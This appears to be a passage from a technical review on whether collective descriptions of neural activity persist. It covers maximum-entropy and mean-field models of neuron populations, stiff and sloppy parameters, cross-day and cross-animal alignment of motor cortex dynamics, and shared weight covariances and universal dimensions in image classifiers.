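The squared term couples every cell to every other. An exact identity, the Hubbard–Stratonovich transformation, replaces these couplings with a single fluctuating field ψ:

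e^(λM²/2N) = √(N/2πλ) ∫ e^(−Nψ²/2λ) e^(ψM) dψ.

To check it, complete the square in ψ and do the Gaussian integral. The gain is that M now appears only to the first power, so e^(ψM) is a product of one factor e^(ψsᵢ) per cell. For any fixed ψ the cells are independent, each with average activity tanh(h + ψ). All correlations between them come from the fluctuations of ψ, whose probability is proportional to e^(−Nf(ψ)), with

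f(ψ) = ψ²/2λ − ln cosh(h + ψ).

The same step works for any k projections φₐ = Σᵢ Wₐᵢsᵢ/√N. Matching the mean activity of each cell and the variances and covariances of the projections gives a model with k hidden fields, in which cell i responds to hᵢ + Σₐ Wₐᵢψₐ. The weight of a cell in a projection is also its sensitivity to the corresponding hidden field. Interactions between cells and shared hidden fields are two descriptions of the same distribution, so we can't tell from a good fit whether the cells influence each other or respond to a common input.

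Biroli, Welling and Vitelli (2026), in *Discovering and decoding latent mean-field structure with variational autoencoders*, trained a network that compresses each activity pattern into a few hidden numbers and treats the cells as independent once those numbers are known. Two hidden numbers were enough to reproduce the population statistics of 40 ganglion cells in the salamander retina.

These models can also be described in a third way, as versions of the Hopfield model, a classic model of memory that stores a pattern by lowering the energy of states that align with it. Its couplings are sums of products of pattern entries, Jᵢⱼ = (1/N) Σₐ ξₐᵢξₐⱼ. A projection model produces couplings of the same form, with weights in place of stored memories. In *High-Dimensional Inference with the generalized Hopfield Model*, Cocco, Monasson and Sessak (2011) added repulsive patterns, which are directions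 that the activity tends to avoid. A projection is repulsive when it varies less than it would if the cells were independent. The hidden field then takes imaginary values. The algebra still works, but we can no longer interpret the field as an input shared by the cells.

Individual patterns are not well defined. As in the linear autoencoder, any invertible matrix can mix the projections without changing the model if the couplings between them change to match. Cocco and colleagues note that even infinite data, which would determine the couplings between cells, can't distinguish a set of attractive patterns from a rotated set. Two fits to the same population could therefore find different patterns that span the same subspace.

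### Why means and variances are not enough

In a large population, the lowest point of f(ψ) usually dominates the integral. Replacing ψ by its value there is called the mean-field approximation. Let m be the average of sᵢ over all cells and frames, and χ the variance of M divided by N. The approximation gives

m = tanh(h + λm) and χ = (1 − m²)/(1 − λ(1 − m²)).

Di Carlo and colleagues show that these equations limit how large χ can be for a given m:

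χ_max = m(1 − m²)/(m − (1 − m²) atanh m).

The limit is strict when activity is sparse. If cells are active in 3 percent of frames on average, the variance of the summed activity can be at most 27 percent above that of independent cells. Weak positive correlations among a thousand cells easily add up to more. Di Carlo and colleagues found that populations consistently exceeded the limit in salamander retina, mouse hippocampus and several other mouse brain areas. Carcamo and Lynn (2026), in *Emergence of criticality in models of real neurons*, found that all 146 mouse recordings they examined exceeded it, sometimes by orders of magnitude.

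A maximum-entropy model with the right mean and variance still exists, but f(ψ) then has two minima of almost equal depth, one for a nearly silent population and one for a highly active one. In the hippocampal data, the difference in depth shrank in proportion to 1/N as Di Carlo and colleagues increased the number of cells, N. Physicists call this the approach to a first-order phase transition, like the one between water and ice.

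Such a model can describe neurons very badly. Suppose 1,000 cells are active in 2 percent of frames on average, and their summed activity has 13 times the variance it would have if the cells were independent. By Carcamo and Lynn's formula for the case of two minima, almost every frame in the model has about 2 percent of the cells active, but about 0.03 percent of frames have 98 percent active. These rare bursts supply the extra variance. Nothing like this happens in the real hippocampus, where states that occur in about 0.04 percent of frames have only about 4 percent of the cells active.

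It would also be easy to mistake similar fitted parameters in these models for a shared collective organization. The 146 recordings differed substantially in brain region, recording method, activity and correlation strength, yet all of them gave h near zero and λ of at least 1. Carcamo and Lynn explain that in large populations, a tiny region of parameter values near the transition corresponds to a huge range of possible measurements, so two unrelated populations can have nearly the same fitted parameters.

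### Which projections? The link to principal components

The summed activity may be the wrong projection. Di Carlo and colleagues first tried random weights on the 1,416 most active hippocampal cells. The mean-field approximation now worked, but matching 30 random projections lowered the entropy by less than one bit out of about 182. Most directions in a space of a thousand dimensions carry almost no information about the correlations.

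Real-valued activity, such as that of artificial units, shows which directions do. For an activity vector x with fixed mean x̄ and covariance matrix Σ, the Lagrange-multiplier argument used for the Ising model gives P(x) proportional to e^(−E(x)), where

E(x) = ½(x − x̄)ᵀJ(x − x̄) and J = Σ⁻¹.

This is a Gaussian distribution, and its coupling matrix J is the inverse covariance. (With this sign convention, a negative off-diagonal entry of J favors joint activity, the reverse of an Ising coupling.) A matrix and its inverse have the same eigenvectors, so the eigenvectors of J are the principal components. A component with variance v has eigenvalue 1/v in J, and moving a distance d from the mean along it raises the energy by d²/(2v). The softest directions, in which the energy rises most slowly, are therefore the leading principal components.

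For example, if two units each have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.8, the variance is 1.8 in the direction where both rise together and 0.2 in the direction where one rises as the other falls. Moving a distance of 1 from the mean raises the energy by 0.28 in the first (soft) direction and by 2.5 in the second (stiff) direction. Dimensionality reduction by principal components keeps the soft direction and drops the stiff one.

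Binary cells follow a similar rule, at least within the mean-field approximation. Di Carlo and colleagues show that the best projections are principal components computed after scaling each cell's activity to unit variance. If ρ is the variance along such a component, matching it lowers the entropy by

ΔS = ½(ρ − 1 − ln ρ),

in natural units, which can be divided by ln 2 to get bits. This is also the divergence between Gaussians with variances ρ and 1. A component with ρ = 1 gives nothing, because independent cells would vary just as much. One with ρ = 10 gives 4.8 bits, and one with ρ = 0.1 gives 1.0 bit. The components with the least variance, which principal component analysis normally discards, can therefore be informative as well. They are the repulsive patterns of Cocco and colleagues.

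Better weights did not remove the two minima, though. For almost every hippocampal component that would lower the entropy substantially, the mean-field solution was inconsistent, as it had been for the summed activity. Matching the large variance of a leading component again required two competing states. The mean and covariance fully determine a Gaussian distribution, but for these cells they leave out something essential, even along the best directions.

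### Matching the whole distribution

Di Carlo and colleagues repaired the model by matching the full distribution of a projection, P(φ). The energy becomes

E(s) = −Σᵢ hᵢsᵢ + NU(φ),

where U can be any function and not just a quadratic one. In Di Carlo, Mignacco and colleagues (2025), *Extended mean-field theories for networks of real neurons*, a shorter account of the work, they note that this is equivalent to one hidden field with an arbitrary distribution. The data fix U in much the same way that they fix the fields hᵢ. In practice the fit uses a histogram of φ with 32 bins.

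They applied this to the component with the largest variance. The fitted U rose faster than a quadratic at large positive φ, where activity is high, and this penalty removed the second minimum. In simulations, the model reproduced each cell's mean activity and the long tail of P(φ) well, and P(φ) had no second peak. The entropy fell by 8.4 bits, which is about 5 percent of the total for independent cells and roughly the contribution of 70 single cells.

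The model also predicted statistics that it was not fitted to. It matched the upper tail of the summed activity, up to the rare frames in which about 4 percent of cells were active. Shuffling the weights among the cells spoiled this match, so the result depends on this projection and not only on a general tendency of the cells to be active together. The model was less accurate for nearly silent frames. It followed the overall trend of the pairwise correlations and reproduced several of the largest.

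Recordings from other brain areas suggest that the penalty on high activity is common. *Curved geometry of collective neural activity across the mouse brain* (Morales, Marchal and Shimazaki, 2026) compared random groups of 30 neurons from 39 mouse brain regions with pairwise models that matched every mean and correlation. The third cumulant of the number of active cells, which reflects how far the distribution leans toward high counts, was below the model's prediction in 87 percent of 2,271 groups. In the regions examined in detail, the pairwise models predicted too many moments of high synchrony. The evidence for individual regions is weaker, since only 10 of the 39 remained significant after correction for multiple tests.

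One projection is far from a complete description. Along the second principal component, the model of Di Carlo and colleagues did little better than independent cells. They estimate that about 100 components, or roughly 200 in their shorter paper, would each lower the entropy by more than one cell's share. Both estimates are far below 1,416 but more than "a few". The team fitted the components one at a time, so it is unclear how much their information overlaps. The results do show that a single well-chosen projection can account for the summed activity of a thousand cells if the model matches the projection's whole distribution.

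None of this tests whether the same projection would appear in another mouse, or in the same mouse a week later. The function U and the distribution P(φ) contain no cell labels, so researchers could compare them directly between animals. The weights, like the retina's metastable states, are tied to particular cells.

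## Cultured neurons and motor cortex recorded over days

Neural activity during the same stimulus or movement can shift over days or weeks, which neuroscientists call representational drift. Drift need not harm performance. *Stable task information from an unstable neural population* describes a proposal that activity changes only in directions that do not carry the information other cells read out. Some combinations of the cells' activity would then stay fixed while single cells change.

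Researchers have looked for such a description in two ways. Some fitted Ising models to small groups of neurons and tracked the fitted parameters. Others tracked the leading principal components of activity in the motor cortex, the brain area that sends movement commands to the spinal cord.

### Stiff and sloppy parameters

Call the 55 fields and couplings of a ten-cell Ising model θ₁ to θ₅₅, and let X₁ to X₅₅ be the quantities they multiply: the activity σᵢ of each cell and the product σᵢσⱼ for each pair. Then

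ln P(σ) = Σₗ θₗXₗ − ln Z.

The derivative of ln Z with respect to θₗ is ⟨Xₗ⟩, the average of Xₗ in the model. The derivative of ln P is therefore Xₗ − ⟨Xₗ⟩. The Fisher information matrix contains the average product of every two such derivatives:

Fₗₘ = ⟨XₗXₘ⟩ − ⟨Xₗ⟩⟨Xₘ⟩.

This is the covariance matrix of the quantities that the model matches. It measures sensitivity because a small change δ in the parameters moves the distribution by a Kullback–Leibler divergence of about ½ Σₗₘ Fₗₘδₗδₘ. For a step of length ε along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ, the divergence is about ½λε². Eigenvectors with large eigenvalues are called stiff directions, where a small step changes the model's behavior a lot. Those with small eigenvalues are called sloppy directions, where even a large step changes it little.

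Here the directions are combinations of fields and couplings, and the stiffest one is the leading principal component of the matched quantities. "Stiff" had nearly the opposite meaning in the Gaussian example above, where it described patterns of activity that hardly vary.

### Neurons in a dish

For *Sloppiness in Spontaneously Active Neuronal Networks* (2015), Panas, Amin and colleagues grew three cultures of hippocampal neurons from rat embryos on arrays of 4,096 electrodes. They recorded spontaneous activity for 15 minutes at a time, across a span of 92 hours in one culture and 44 hours in the other two. Spike shapes on each electrode stayed similar throughout, which suggests that the electrodes kept recording the same cells.

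The overall distribution of firing rates barely changed from one recording to the next, but about a quarter of the cells raised or lowered their firing rate by more than half. Correlations between pairs of cells changed even more.

Panas and colleagues then fitted pairwise models to 100 random groups of ten cells per culture, using 5-millisecond windows. On average, a single eigenvector accounted for about 80 percent of a group's Fisher matrix. When they projected the fitted parameters onto the eigenvectors, the values along stiff directions stayed almost constant between recordings, while those along sloppy directions changed the most. In one group recorded twice, 18 hours apart, the squared correlation between recordings was 0.61 for the full set of parameters and 0.99 for the stiffest eigenvector.

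Some of this pattern would appear even if the culture had not changed. With n independent windows, estimation error scatters the fitted parameters along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ with a variance of about 1/(nλ), so sloppy directions, where λ is small, always look less stable. Panas and colleagues therefore generated artificial recordings from the fitted models and refitted the models to them. The changes in the real recordings were clearly larger than this scatter.

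The stability was also temporary. After about two days, the sensitive parameters began to change as well.

### A few busy cells

In the cultures, a stiff direction depended mostly on a few cells, whereas a collective quantity would combine small contributions from all the cells in a group. Only a subset of the parameters contributed much to the leading eigenvector, and these belonged to the most active cells. The correlation between a parameter's sensitivity and the firing rate of its cell or pair was above 0.85 in every culture. Sensitivity had no significant relationship with how strongly the cells were correlated.

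Simulations show that the method can find a collective direction when there is one. Panas and colleagues simulated four networks of 4,000 model neurons with increasingly strong excitatory connections. In the most synchronized network, the cells behaved alike and nearly every parameter contributed to the stiffest direction. A recording of 140 neurons in the visual cortex of an anesthetized monkey was at the other extreme. Its stiff directions lined up with individual parameters even more closely than those of the cultures did. (It was a single 15-minute recording, so it can't show whether those directions last.)

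Panas and colleagues conclude that a small subnetwork of stable, highly active neurons keeps the group's behavior steady while the other neurons can change. This is evidence that some single cells are more stable than others, but it gives little support to the idea that a collective description persists when all the individual cells have changed.

The link between sensitivity and firing rate is also partly mathematical, because the diagonal entry of F for a cell's field is the variance of that cell's activity. In 5-millisecond windows, a cell that fires ten times per second has almost ten times the variance of one that fires once per second, whatever its role in the network.

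Which parameters count as stiff depends on the number used to represent silence. Suppose two independent cells each fire in 10 percent of windows. If silence is −1, as in this study, the entry of F is 0.59 for their coupling and 0.36 for each field. If silence is 0, the entries are 0.01 and 0.09. The same distribution is therefore more sensitive to the coupling than to either field in the first convention, but about nine times less sensitive to it in the second.

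### When the stiff directions move

Stiffness measures how much a change along a direction would matter, and some changes in the brain matter a great deal, so a stiff direction need not stay fixed. Ponce-Alvarez, Mochol and colleagues studied the auditory cortex of six anesthetized rats in *Cortical state transitions and stimulus response evolve along stiff and sloppy parameter dimensions, respectively* (2020). Under anesthesia, the cortex drifts between synchronized states, in which the whole population repeatedly falls silent together, and desynchronized states, in which firing is more continuous.

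They divided each recording into 100-second periods and fitted a separate model of ten cells to each period, repeating this for 10 or 20 groups per rat. They then correlated the values from one period with those from a period half an hour later:

| Quantity | Correlation after half an hour |
|---|---|
| Entries of the Fisher matrix | 0.88 |
| Firing rates | 0.73 |
| Fields | 0.55 |
| Pairwise correlations | 0.36 |
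| Couplings | 0.23 |

The Fisher matrix was the most reproducible description, but that does not make it a reproducible collective mode. Most of its entries were close to zero, so a few large ones dominate the correlation, and its rows and columns refer to particular cells. The firing rates of single cells were far more stable than the couplings, which are meant to describe how the cells act together.

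As in the cultures, the parameters moved mostly along sloppy directions. Movement along stiff directions accompanied changes in cortical state, which Ponce-Alvarez and colleagues measured as the fraction of 20-millisecond windows in which no recorded cell fired. In five of the six rats, the firing rates and correlations tied to the most sensitive parameters followed this measure most closely. Short clicks, by contrast, caused larger relative changes in the firing of sloppy cells than of stiff ones.

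Ponce-Alvarez and colleagues called a cell stiff if its sensitivity was above the median and sloppy otherwise. A randomly chosen stiff cell fired faster than a randomly chosen sloppy cell at least 96 percent of the time, so stiff cells were almost the same group as busy cells. The stiff cells were also more strongly correlated with each other and more central in the network of correlations. Simulated data with the same firing rates and a shared rise and fall in activity did not reproduce that network, so firing rates can't fully explain it. Still, the most sensitive part of these models was a core of busy cells whose activity followed the changing state of the whole cortex.

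### The same monkey, up to two years later

Over longer periods, electrodes implanted in a living brain often pick up different cells. Gallego, Perich and colleagues (2020), in *Long-term stability of cortical population dynamics underlying consistent behavior*, asked whether they could still recognize the population's activity. They trained six monkeys to move a handle from a central point to one of several targets, usually eight, and recorded through 96-electrode arrays for three weeks to two years. The movements were consistent, with hand velocities during reaches to the same target having an average correlation above 0.77 across days for every monkey.

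The comparison had four steps:

1. They smoothed the firing rates on each electrode and arranged the data so that each row of the tables for day A and day B referred to the same moment of a reach to the same target.
2. They found the principal components of each day separately and kept the first ten for the motor cortex. The activity along these components over time is known as the latent dynamics.
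3. They applied canonical correlation analysis to the two tables of components, L_A and L_B. This gives a 10-by-10 matrix for each day, M_A and M_B, which together map the two days into shared coordinates.
4. They trained a decoder to predict hand velocity from L_A, then tested it on L_BM_BM_A⁻¹, which is day B's activity expressed in day A's coordinates.

To summarize each pair of days, they averaged the four largest canonical correlations and divided by the average for two sets of trials from a single day. The results for the motor cortex are from one monkey. The premotor cortex, which prepares movements, provides an example of predicting the target before the hand moves:

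| Measure | Across days, not aligned | Across days, aligned | Same day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of motor cortex components | 0.38 | 0.93 | 1 |
| Correct predictions of the target from premotor cortex | 23% | 54% | 73% |

The 23 percent figure comes from the recorded activity, without principal components. Guessing among eight targets would give 12.5 percent. In the motor cortex, a decoder trained on one day and applied to aligned activity 16 days later was nearly as accurate as one trained on the later day. Gallego and colleagues found similar stability in all four motor cortex implants, and over shorter periods in an area that processes touch and body position.

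The increase from 0.38 to 0.93 is less impressive than it looks. Without alignment, each component from day A is compared with the component of the same rank from day B. If two components merely swap ranks, their correlation can fall to zero even though the same activity is present on both days. Alignment is chosen to give the best match, and the summary score includes only the best four of ten dimensions. A more informative result is that the aligned score came close to the score for two sets of trials from the same day.

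### What the alignment could hide

Canonical correlation analysis might be flexible enough to make unrelated activity look alike. Gallego and colleagues tested this with artificial data that kept some properties of the recordings and destroyed others:

- Multiplying each trial's components by a cosine wave kept the average firing rates and the separation between targets, but changed the time course. The aligned correlations fell.
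- Random data with the same covariance between neurons and between targets, but not the same covariance over time, also aligned less well.
- They fitted each cell with a tuning curve, which predicts its firing rate from the direction and speed of the hand, and simulated both days from these curves. The simulated days aligned less well than the real ones.
- Finding the alignment from one average firing rate per cell and trial, without any time course, gave lower correlations and worse decoding.

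These controls show that the method does not find a near-perfect match between every pair of recordings. The tuning control is weaker because it depends on how good the tuning curves are, and a richer model of how each cell responds to movement might account for more of the match.

No control can rule out a linear change in the activity itself. Gallego and colleagues acknowledge that their method would remove such a change along with the effects of recording different cells, and that they can't easily tell how likely it is. They also refitted the map for every pair of days. Their result therefore shows only that the activity is stable up to an invertible linear map. All optimal runs of a linear autoencoder agree in this same weak sense.

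The study also can't show that the components are more stable than the cells. Much of the apparent change in single cells came from electrodes picking up different cells, and Gallego and colleagues note that earlier studies disagreed about whether the same cell changes its tuning within a few days. If the cells themselves were stable, the components would be stable too. A proper comparison would require recording the same cells throughout and scoring the cells and the components each against their own same-day limit.

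### From one animal to another

Different animals share no cells, so a match between them can't come from recording the same cells. Safaie, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *Preserved neural dynamics across animals performing similar behaviour*, applied nearly the same procedure to three monkeys reaching for eight targets. They compared all 126 pairs of sessions from different monkeys. Ten principal components captured about 60 percent of the variance in each session.

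After alignment, the correlations between monkeys were nearly as high as those within one session of a single monkey, and far higher than in a control that mismatched the targets and used random stretches of the recording. A decoder trained on one monkey predicted another monkey's hand path well, though significantly less well than a decoder trained on the same animal. Without alignment, the decoder trained on another monkey did much worse.

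Aligning neural activity across animals requires knowing each trial's target, which could give the decoder part of the answer. Safaie and colleagues checked for this by using separate trials to fit the alignment, train the decoder and test it, and the accuracy hardly changed.

They repeated the comparison with Procrustes alignment and found similar correlations. This is stronger evidence than canonical correlation alone, because Procrustes alignment can't stretch some directions more than others.

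The result also held in a second task, in which monkeys moved between random targets instead of making eight standard reaches. Safaie and colleagues matched up to 29 kinds of movement between animals, and the components still aligned, even with only about 20 neurons per animal. Four mice pulling a joystick also showed shared dynamics in the motor cortex and in the striatum, a deeper structure involved in controlling movement. The mice moved less consistently than the monkeys, and their correlations were lower.

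### Does shared behavior explain the match?

The animals were all doing the same thing, which could be enough to make their brain activity similar. *Progressively shifting patterns of co-modulation among premotor cortex neurons carry dynamically similar signals during action execution and observation* describes concretely what the alignment between monkeys captures. In both brains, the activity for a reach at 0 degrees is closer to the activity for a reach at 45 degrees than to the activity for one at 180 degrees, and the reaches themselves are related in the same way.

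Several of Safaie and colleagues' results point in this direction. Pairs of sessions with more similar movements had more similar dynamics, and mismatching the movements in the random-target task made the dynamics less similar. The strongest evidence is that dynamics were much more alike between two monkeys doing the same task than within one monkey doing two different but related tasks, so they depended more on the task than on the individual brain.

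The components also matched between monkeys during planning, while the animals waited for the signal to move. A classifier trained on one animal could predict a second animal's intended target almost as well as one trained on that second animal. Feedback from the moving arm therefore can't be the whole explanation. But the monkeys were all choosing among the same eight directions, so the task could still have imposed a common structure.

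Safaie and colleagues argue from simulations that similar behavior is necessary but not sufficient for similar neural dynamics. They trained recurrent networks, in which units feed their activity back to each other, to produce the monkeys' reaches. Some networks were trained with an extra penalty, equal to a constant times the sum of the four largest squared canonical correlations with a previously trained network. Increasing the constant made the networks' dynamics less similar, but their reaches stayed about as accurate and as similar to each other.

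Different dynamics can therefore produce the same movements. But these networks were explicitly trained to differ, so they don't show whether ordinary training or brain development would produce such solutions. Gallego and colleagues cite another simulation in which recurrent networks accurately reproduced recorded muscle activity, but resembled the motor cortex only when trained with additional constraints.

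Safaie and colleagues suggest that members of a species share brain development that would limit the dynamics their circuits can produce, which would help explain why activity matches between animals. None of the recordings isolates that influence, because every successful match between animals also involved matched behavior. A more direct test would remove all the activity that can be predicted from the target and the hand's movement, then check whether the remaining activity still aligns.

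## Image classifiers: different neurons, shared covariances

Artificial networks allow a cleaner comparison than animals, because researchers can train the same design repeatedly on the same data and record every unit. In *Convergent Learning*, an early example, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) trained several image classifiers separately and matched units between them. Some units matched one-to-one across networks, while others matched only as small groups spanning similar low-dimensional subspaces.

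Guth, Ménard and colleagues (2023), in *A Rainbow in Deep Network Black Boxes*, propose a "rainbow model" in which different training runs share the covariance matrix of each layer's weights, but there is no particular reason to expect single units to match. The collective modes in this section are mostly eigenvectors of that covariance matrix, not principal components of the activity.

### Neurons as random draws

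Each unit has a list w of incoming weights, one for every unit in the layer below, so we can picture it as a point in that layer's activation space. A layer of 500 units is then a cloud of 500 points. The rainbow model assumes that training determines the distribution of these points and that each unit is an independent random draw from that distribution. Two runs are like two random samples from the same human population, which contain different people but have nearly the same average height.

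After such a layer, the similarity of two inputs x and x′ is an average over the d units:

k(x, x′) = (1/d) Σᵢ σ(wᵢ·x) σ(wᵢ·x′),

where σ is the nonlinearity. By the law of large numbers, this average approaches a fixed value as d grows, whichever units the run happened to draw. For example, take ReLU units whose weights come from a standard normal distribution, and two perpendicular inputs of length 1. The expected similarity is 1/(2π), or about 0.159. From one draw of the layer to the next, its standard deviation is 0.047 with 100 units and 0.005 with 10,000 units.

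If every pair of inputs has the same similarity in two runs, the runs' activation vectors φ(x) and φ′(x) differ only by a rotation or reflection A, so φ′(x) ≈ Aφ(x). Procrustes alignment finds this A.

The rotation also affects the next layer. A unit with weights w′ in the second run computes

w′·φ′(x) ≈ w′·Aφ(x) = (Aᵀw′)·φ(x).

A unit with weights w′ in the second run therefore does the same job as a unit with weights w in the first if w′ = Aw. The model assumes that the distribution of the next layer's weights rotates in this way, and that layers depend on each other only through such rotations. If the weights have covariance C in the first run, they have covariance ACAᵀ in the second, with the same eigenvalues and rotated eigenvectors.

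Under these assumptions, Guth and colleagues prove that the network's output and the aligned activations of every layer converge to fixed limits as the network gets wider. They align by rotation because the convergence rate for rotations does not depend on the number of input dimensions. Reordering the units would eventually work too, but the width it needs grows very quickly with that number.

This suggests one explanation for the one-to-one matches that Li and colleagues found. Two large samples from the same distribution will contain some similar draws by chance, so a unit can have a close match in another run even if training does not reliably produce that unit.

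In the simplest version of the model, the cloud is Gaussian with mean zero, so its covariance C determines it completely. The weight matrix is then W = GC^(1/2), where the entries of G are independent standard normals. C^(1/2) preserves the directions with large eigenvalues and shrinks the others, and G projects the result onto random directions. C therefore contains everything the layer has learned, while the individual neurons remain random. Under other conditions, a shared subspace can force networks to share neurons as well.

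### Do wider networks agree more?

Guth and colleagues tested convergence in scattering networks, which use fixed wavelet filters to detect patterns such as edges and learn only how to combine the resulting channels. They trained versions with seven hidden layers on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten classes, and varied the width by a factor of 64. They fitted the alignment on training images and measured the remaining error on test images. In every layer, this error fell as width increased.

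They repeated the test on ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, using the much larger ImageNet dataset. The error again fell in most layers, but in the last few, even at the greatest width tested, it was still about as large as the activations.

Two wide networks agree up to a rotation even before training, because their weights start as independent random draws and so already satisfy the model's assumptions. The fact that the activations converge therefore does not show that the runs have learned the same thing.

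The covariances are more informative, because training changes them. To compare them across many runs, Guth and colleagues used smaller scattering networks with three hidden layers, which reached 84 percent accuracy. After alignment, the weight covariances of separately trained networks had the same leading eigenvectors, and the covariances approached a common limit as the networks got wider.

These covariances also had low rank. In a layer 128 units wide, about 30 eigenvectors contained the useful information, and projecting the weights onto them did not reduce accuracy. The remaining eigenvalues looked like those of random starting weights. In the deeper networks trained on ImageNet, including ResNet-18, the learned part also had far fewer dimensions than the layer, typically growing from about 10 in early layers to about 60 in late ones.

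Much of this shared structure comes from the images. In the seven-layer scattering networks, the principal components of the incoming activity were almost as good a basis for the weights as the weights' own eigenvectors. The match was closest in early layers, and deeper layers depended more on the class labels.

### New networks from the covariances alone

If the covariances contain everything a network has learned, it should be possible to build a working network from them without copying any neuron. Guth and colleagues did this with the covariances of one trained scattering network:

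1. They drew random first-layer weights from a Gaussian distribution with the learned covariance.
2. They ran training images through the new layer and found the rotation that best aligned its activations with the trained network's.
3. They rotated the next layer's covariance to match, drew new weights from it, and repeated the process up to the last hidden layer.
4. They either rotated the trained network's final classifier to fit the new activations or trained a new one.

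At the largest width, the results on CIFAR-10 were:

| Network | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Trained normally | 92% |
| Sampled from the covariances | 85% |
| Sampled, with the final classifier retrained | 89% |

The sampled networks got closer to the trained ones as width increased. Guth and colleagues note that most methods of this kind without learned features stay below 83 percent accuracy. But they cite one based on an infinitely wide, untrained convolutional network that reaches 90 percent, so high accuracy alone does not prove that the learned covariances are necessary.

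Training mostly stretched the cloud of weights along a few directions and barely changed where each unit lay relative to the others. Undoing this stretch after training almost recovered the starting weights. In this network, the random starting weights therefore determined which unit did what, while training determined the weight covariance. The random order of the training examples had a negligible effect.

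The sampling result holds only for wide scattering networks on CIFAR-10. Guth and colleagues found the Gaussian model inadequate for scattering networks trained on ImageNet at the widths people use in practice. They note that this fits with reports that some single units in ImageNet classifiers specialize in recognizable things. The result also depends on the scattering networks' fixed wavelet filters. Ordinary convolutional networks learn filters tuned to particular orientations and levels of detail, and sampling from a single Gaussian distribution can't reproduce them.

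The Gaussian model is also hard to reconcile with Godfrey and colleagues' finding that an image classifier recovered much better from a reordering of its units than from a rotation. Randomly rotating the rows of G gives another matrix of independent normal numbers, so under the model a rotated layer should work about as well as the original once later layers have adapted.

### Eigenvectors across seeds, datasets and labels

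*On the universality of neural encodings in CNNs* (Guth and Ménard, 2024) extended the comparison to VGG, an older type of image classifier. A convolutional layer combines both neighboring pixels and channels. Guth and Ménard first studied the spatial part, the weights over neighboring pixels. From the second layer onward, the leading eigenvectors of the spatial part were nearly the same across layers, filter sizes and datasets. They appeared even in networks trained on randomly assigned labels.

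They then fixed the spatial filters to these patterns and trained only the channel weights. The results below are for this restricted architecture, although it kept most of the original's accuracy.

The first layers of two networks can be compared without alignment because both receive the same pixels, but later layers must be aligned before their shared structure is visible. In the second layer of two networks trained on CIFAR-10, the weight eigenvectors did not correspond until Guth and Ménard aligned the first-layer activations. The leading eigenvectors then matched closely.

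To compare whole covariances, they used a score based on the overlap of two Gaussian clouds. A score of 0 is the similarity between a covariance and a randomly rotated copy of itself, and 1 is the similarity expected from estimating the same covariance again with a new sample of neurons. They made four kinds of comparison:

| Difference between the two networks | Similarity of the channel covariances |
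|---|---|
| Random seed only | High, and taken as the most one can expect |
| Training images, including two ImageNet subsets with no classes in common | High over a range of layers, then fading toward the output |
| Two different sets of random labels | High up to the fifth layer |
| True labels and random labels | About 0.2 |

The low score between networks trained on true labels and networks trained on random labels shows that the alignment cannot make just any two networks look alike. It also shows that the images and the architecture do not fully determine the channel covariances. However, the networks with random labels trained for four times as long, so the difference in labels may not be the only reason for the low score.

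The alignment is fitted to activations, not weights, so the procedure does not guarantee that the weights will agree. Their agreement is not entirely independent evidence, though, because the leading weight eigenvectors tend to follow the leading principal components of the incoming activity. Aligning the activity will therefore usually bring the weights closer too.

Single eigenvectors can still differ between runs when the two covariances are almost identical. Suppose two directions have variances of 1.01 and 1.00 and are uncorrelated in one run, but have a covariance of 0.01 in another. That change turns the leading eigenvector by 32 degrees. If the variances were 2 and 1, the same change would turn it by only 0.6 degrees. The two eigenvectors span the same plane in both cases. When two eigenvalues are close, the plane is therefore reproducible but the axes within it are not. Guth and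 Ménard saw a mild form of this in the spatial filters, where eigenvectors with similar eigenvalues sometimes swapped ranks.

Small eigenvalues are hard to distinguish from noise because a layer often has no more units than inputs, which is a small sample for estimating a large covariance matrix. With equal numbers of units and inputs, an eigenvalue has to exceed four times the variance of the starting weights to stand out. Guth and Ménard set eigenvalues below the threshold to zero, so their score covers only the part of the covariance that clearly changed during training.

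### How much do untrained networks share?

Networks can also resemble each other because they process the same images with similar architectures. Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, measured how much similarity this produces. They compared the second-to-last layers of 162 vision models on 22,248 photographs of objects.

For each model, Mahner and colleagues made a table S of the similarities between all pairs of images and approximated it as S ≈ WWᵀ, where W has one row per image and 50 columns, which they call dimensions. A dimension might have large values for animals, or for round objects. They allow only positive numbers and zero in W, which rules out most rotations of its columns. If W could contain negative numbers, any rotation would give the same WWᵀ, and there would be little point in asking whether a single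 column recurs.

For each pair of models, the 50 dimensions of one were matched one to one with the 50 dimensions of the other. A dimension's universality score is its average squared cosine with its partners, corrected for the agreement that remains after shuffling the images. Scores among trained models averaged 0.196, with a maximum of 0.54. Repeating the factorization on one model gave a median score of 0.84, so even the most widely shared dimensions recurred only partly across models.

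This is a harder test than retraining, since the models differ in architecture, training data and task. But it doesn't show how much the dimensions of a single design would change if it were retrained with a different seed, because the 0.84 comes from rerunning the factorization on a fixed model.

The shared dimensions were easier to interpret. Human raters found no clear theme in 78 percent of the least universal dimensions, compared with 4 percent of the most universal. But dimensions specific to one model contributed about as much to that model's similarity table as shared ones did (the correlation between universality and contribution was 0.01).

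The controls used the same procedure on random noise, on the leading principal components of the raw pixels, and on untrained versions of 79 architectures:

| Source of the dimensions | Compared with | Average universality |
|---|---|---|
| Trained models | Other trained models | 0.196 |
| Random noise | Trained models | 0.030 |
| Pixels | Trained models | 0.031 |
| Untrained networks | Trained models | 0.047 |
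| Untrained networks | Other untrained networks | 0.223 |

Noise scores slightly above zero because the correction turns negative values into zeros but keeps some chance matches.

Untrained networks thus agreed with each other about as much as trained ones did. (The small difference between 0.223 and 0.196 means little, because the scores come from different sets of networks.) The untrained networks' agreement can only come from the images and from what the architectures have in common, so a similar score among trained networks is weak evidence that training led them to the same solution.

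Training seems to replace the dimensions that untrained networks share with a different shared set. If trained models had kept the original dimensions, the match between the two groups would have scored much higher than 0.047. The learned dimensions are also more closely related to biological vision. Trained models with more universal dimensions were better at predicting activity in the inferior temporal cortex of macaques, an area involved in recognizing objects. The correlation was 0.74 among trained models and 0.06 among untrained networks.

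### A universal subspace of weights?

*The Universal Weight Subspace Hypothesis* (Kaushik, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025) makes the much broader claim that networks of a given architecture learn weights in a shared low-dimensional subspace, largely regardless of starting weights, data and task. Its evidence comes from more than 1,200 models, including language models and image classifiers.

Their method subtracts the average weights of many models and finds the principal components of what remains. A few components captured most of the variance, far fewer than would be needed if each model had its own independent subspace.

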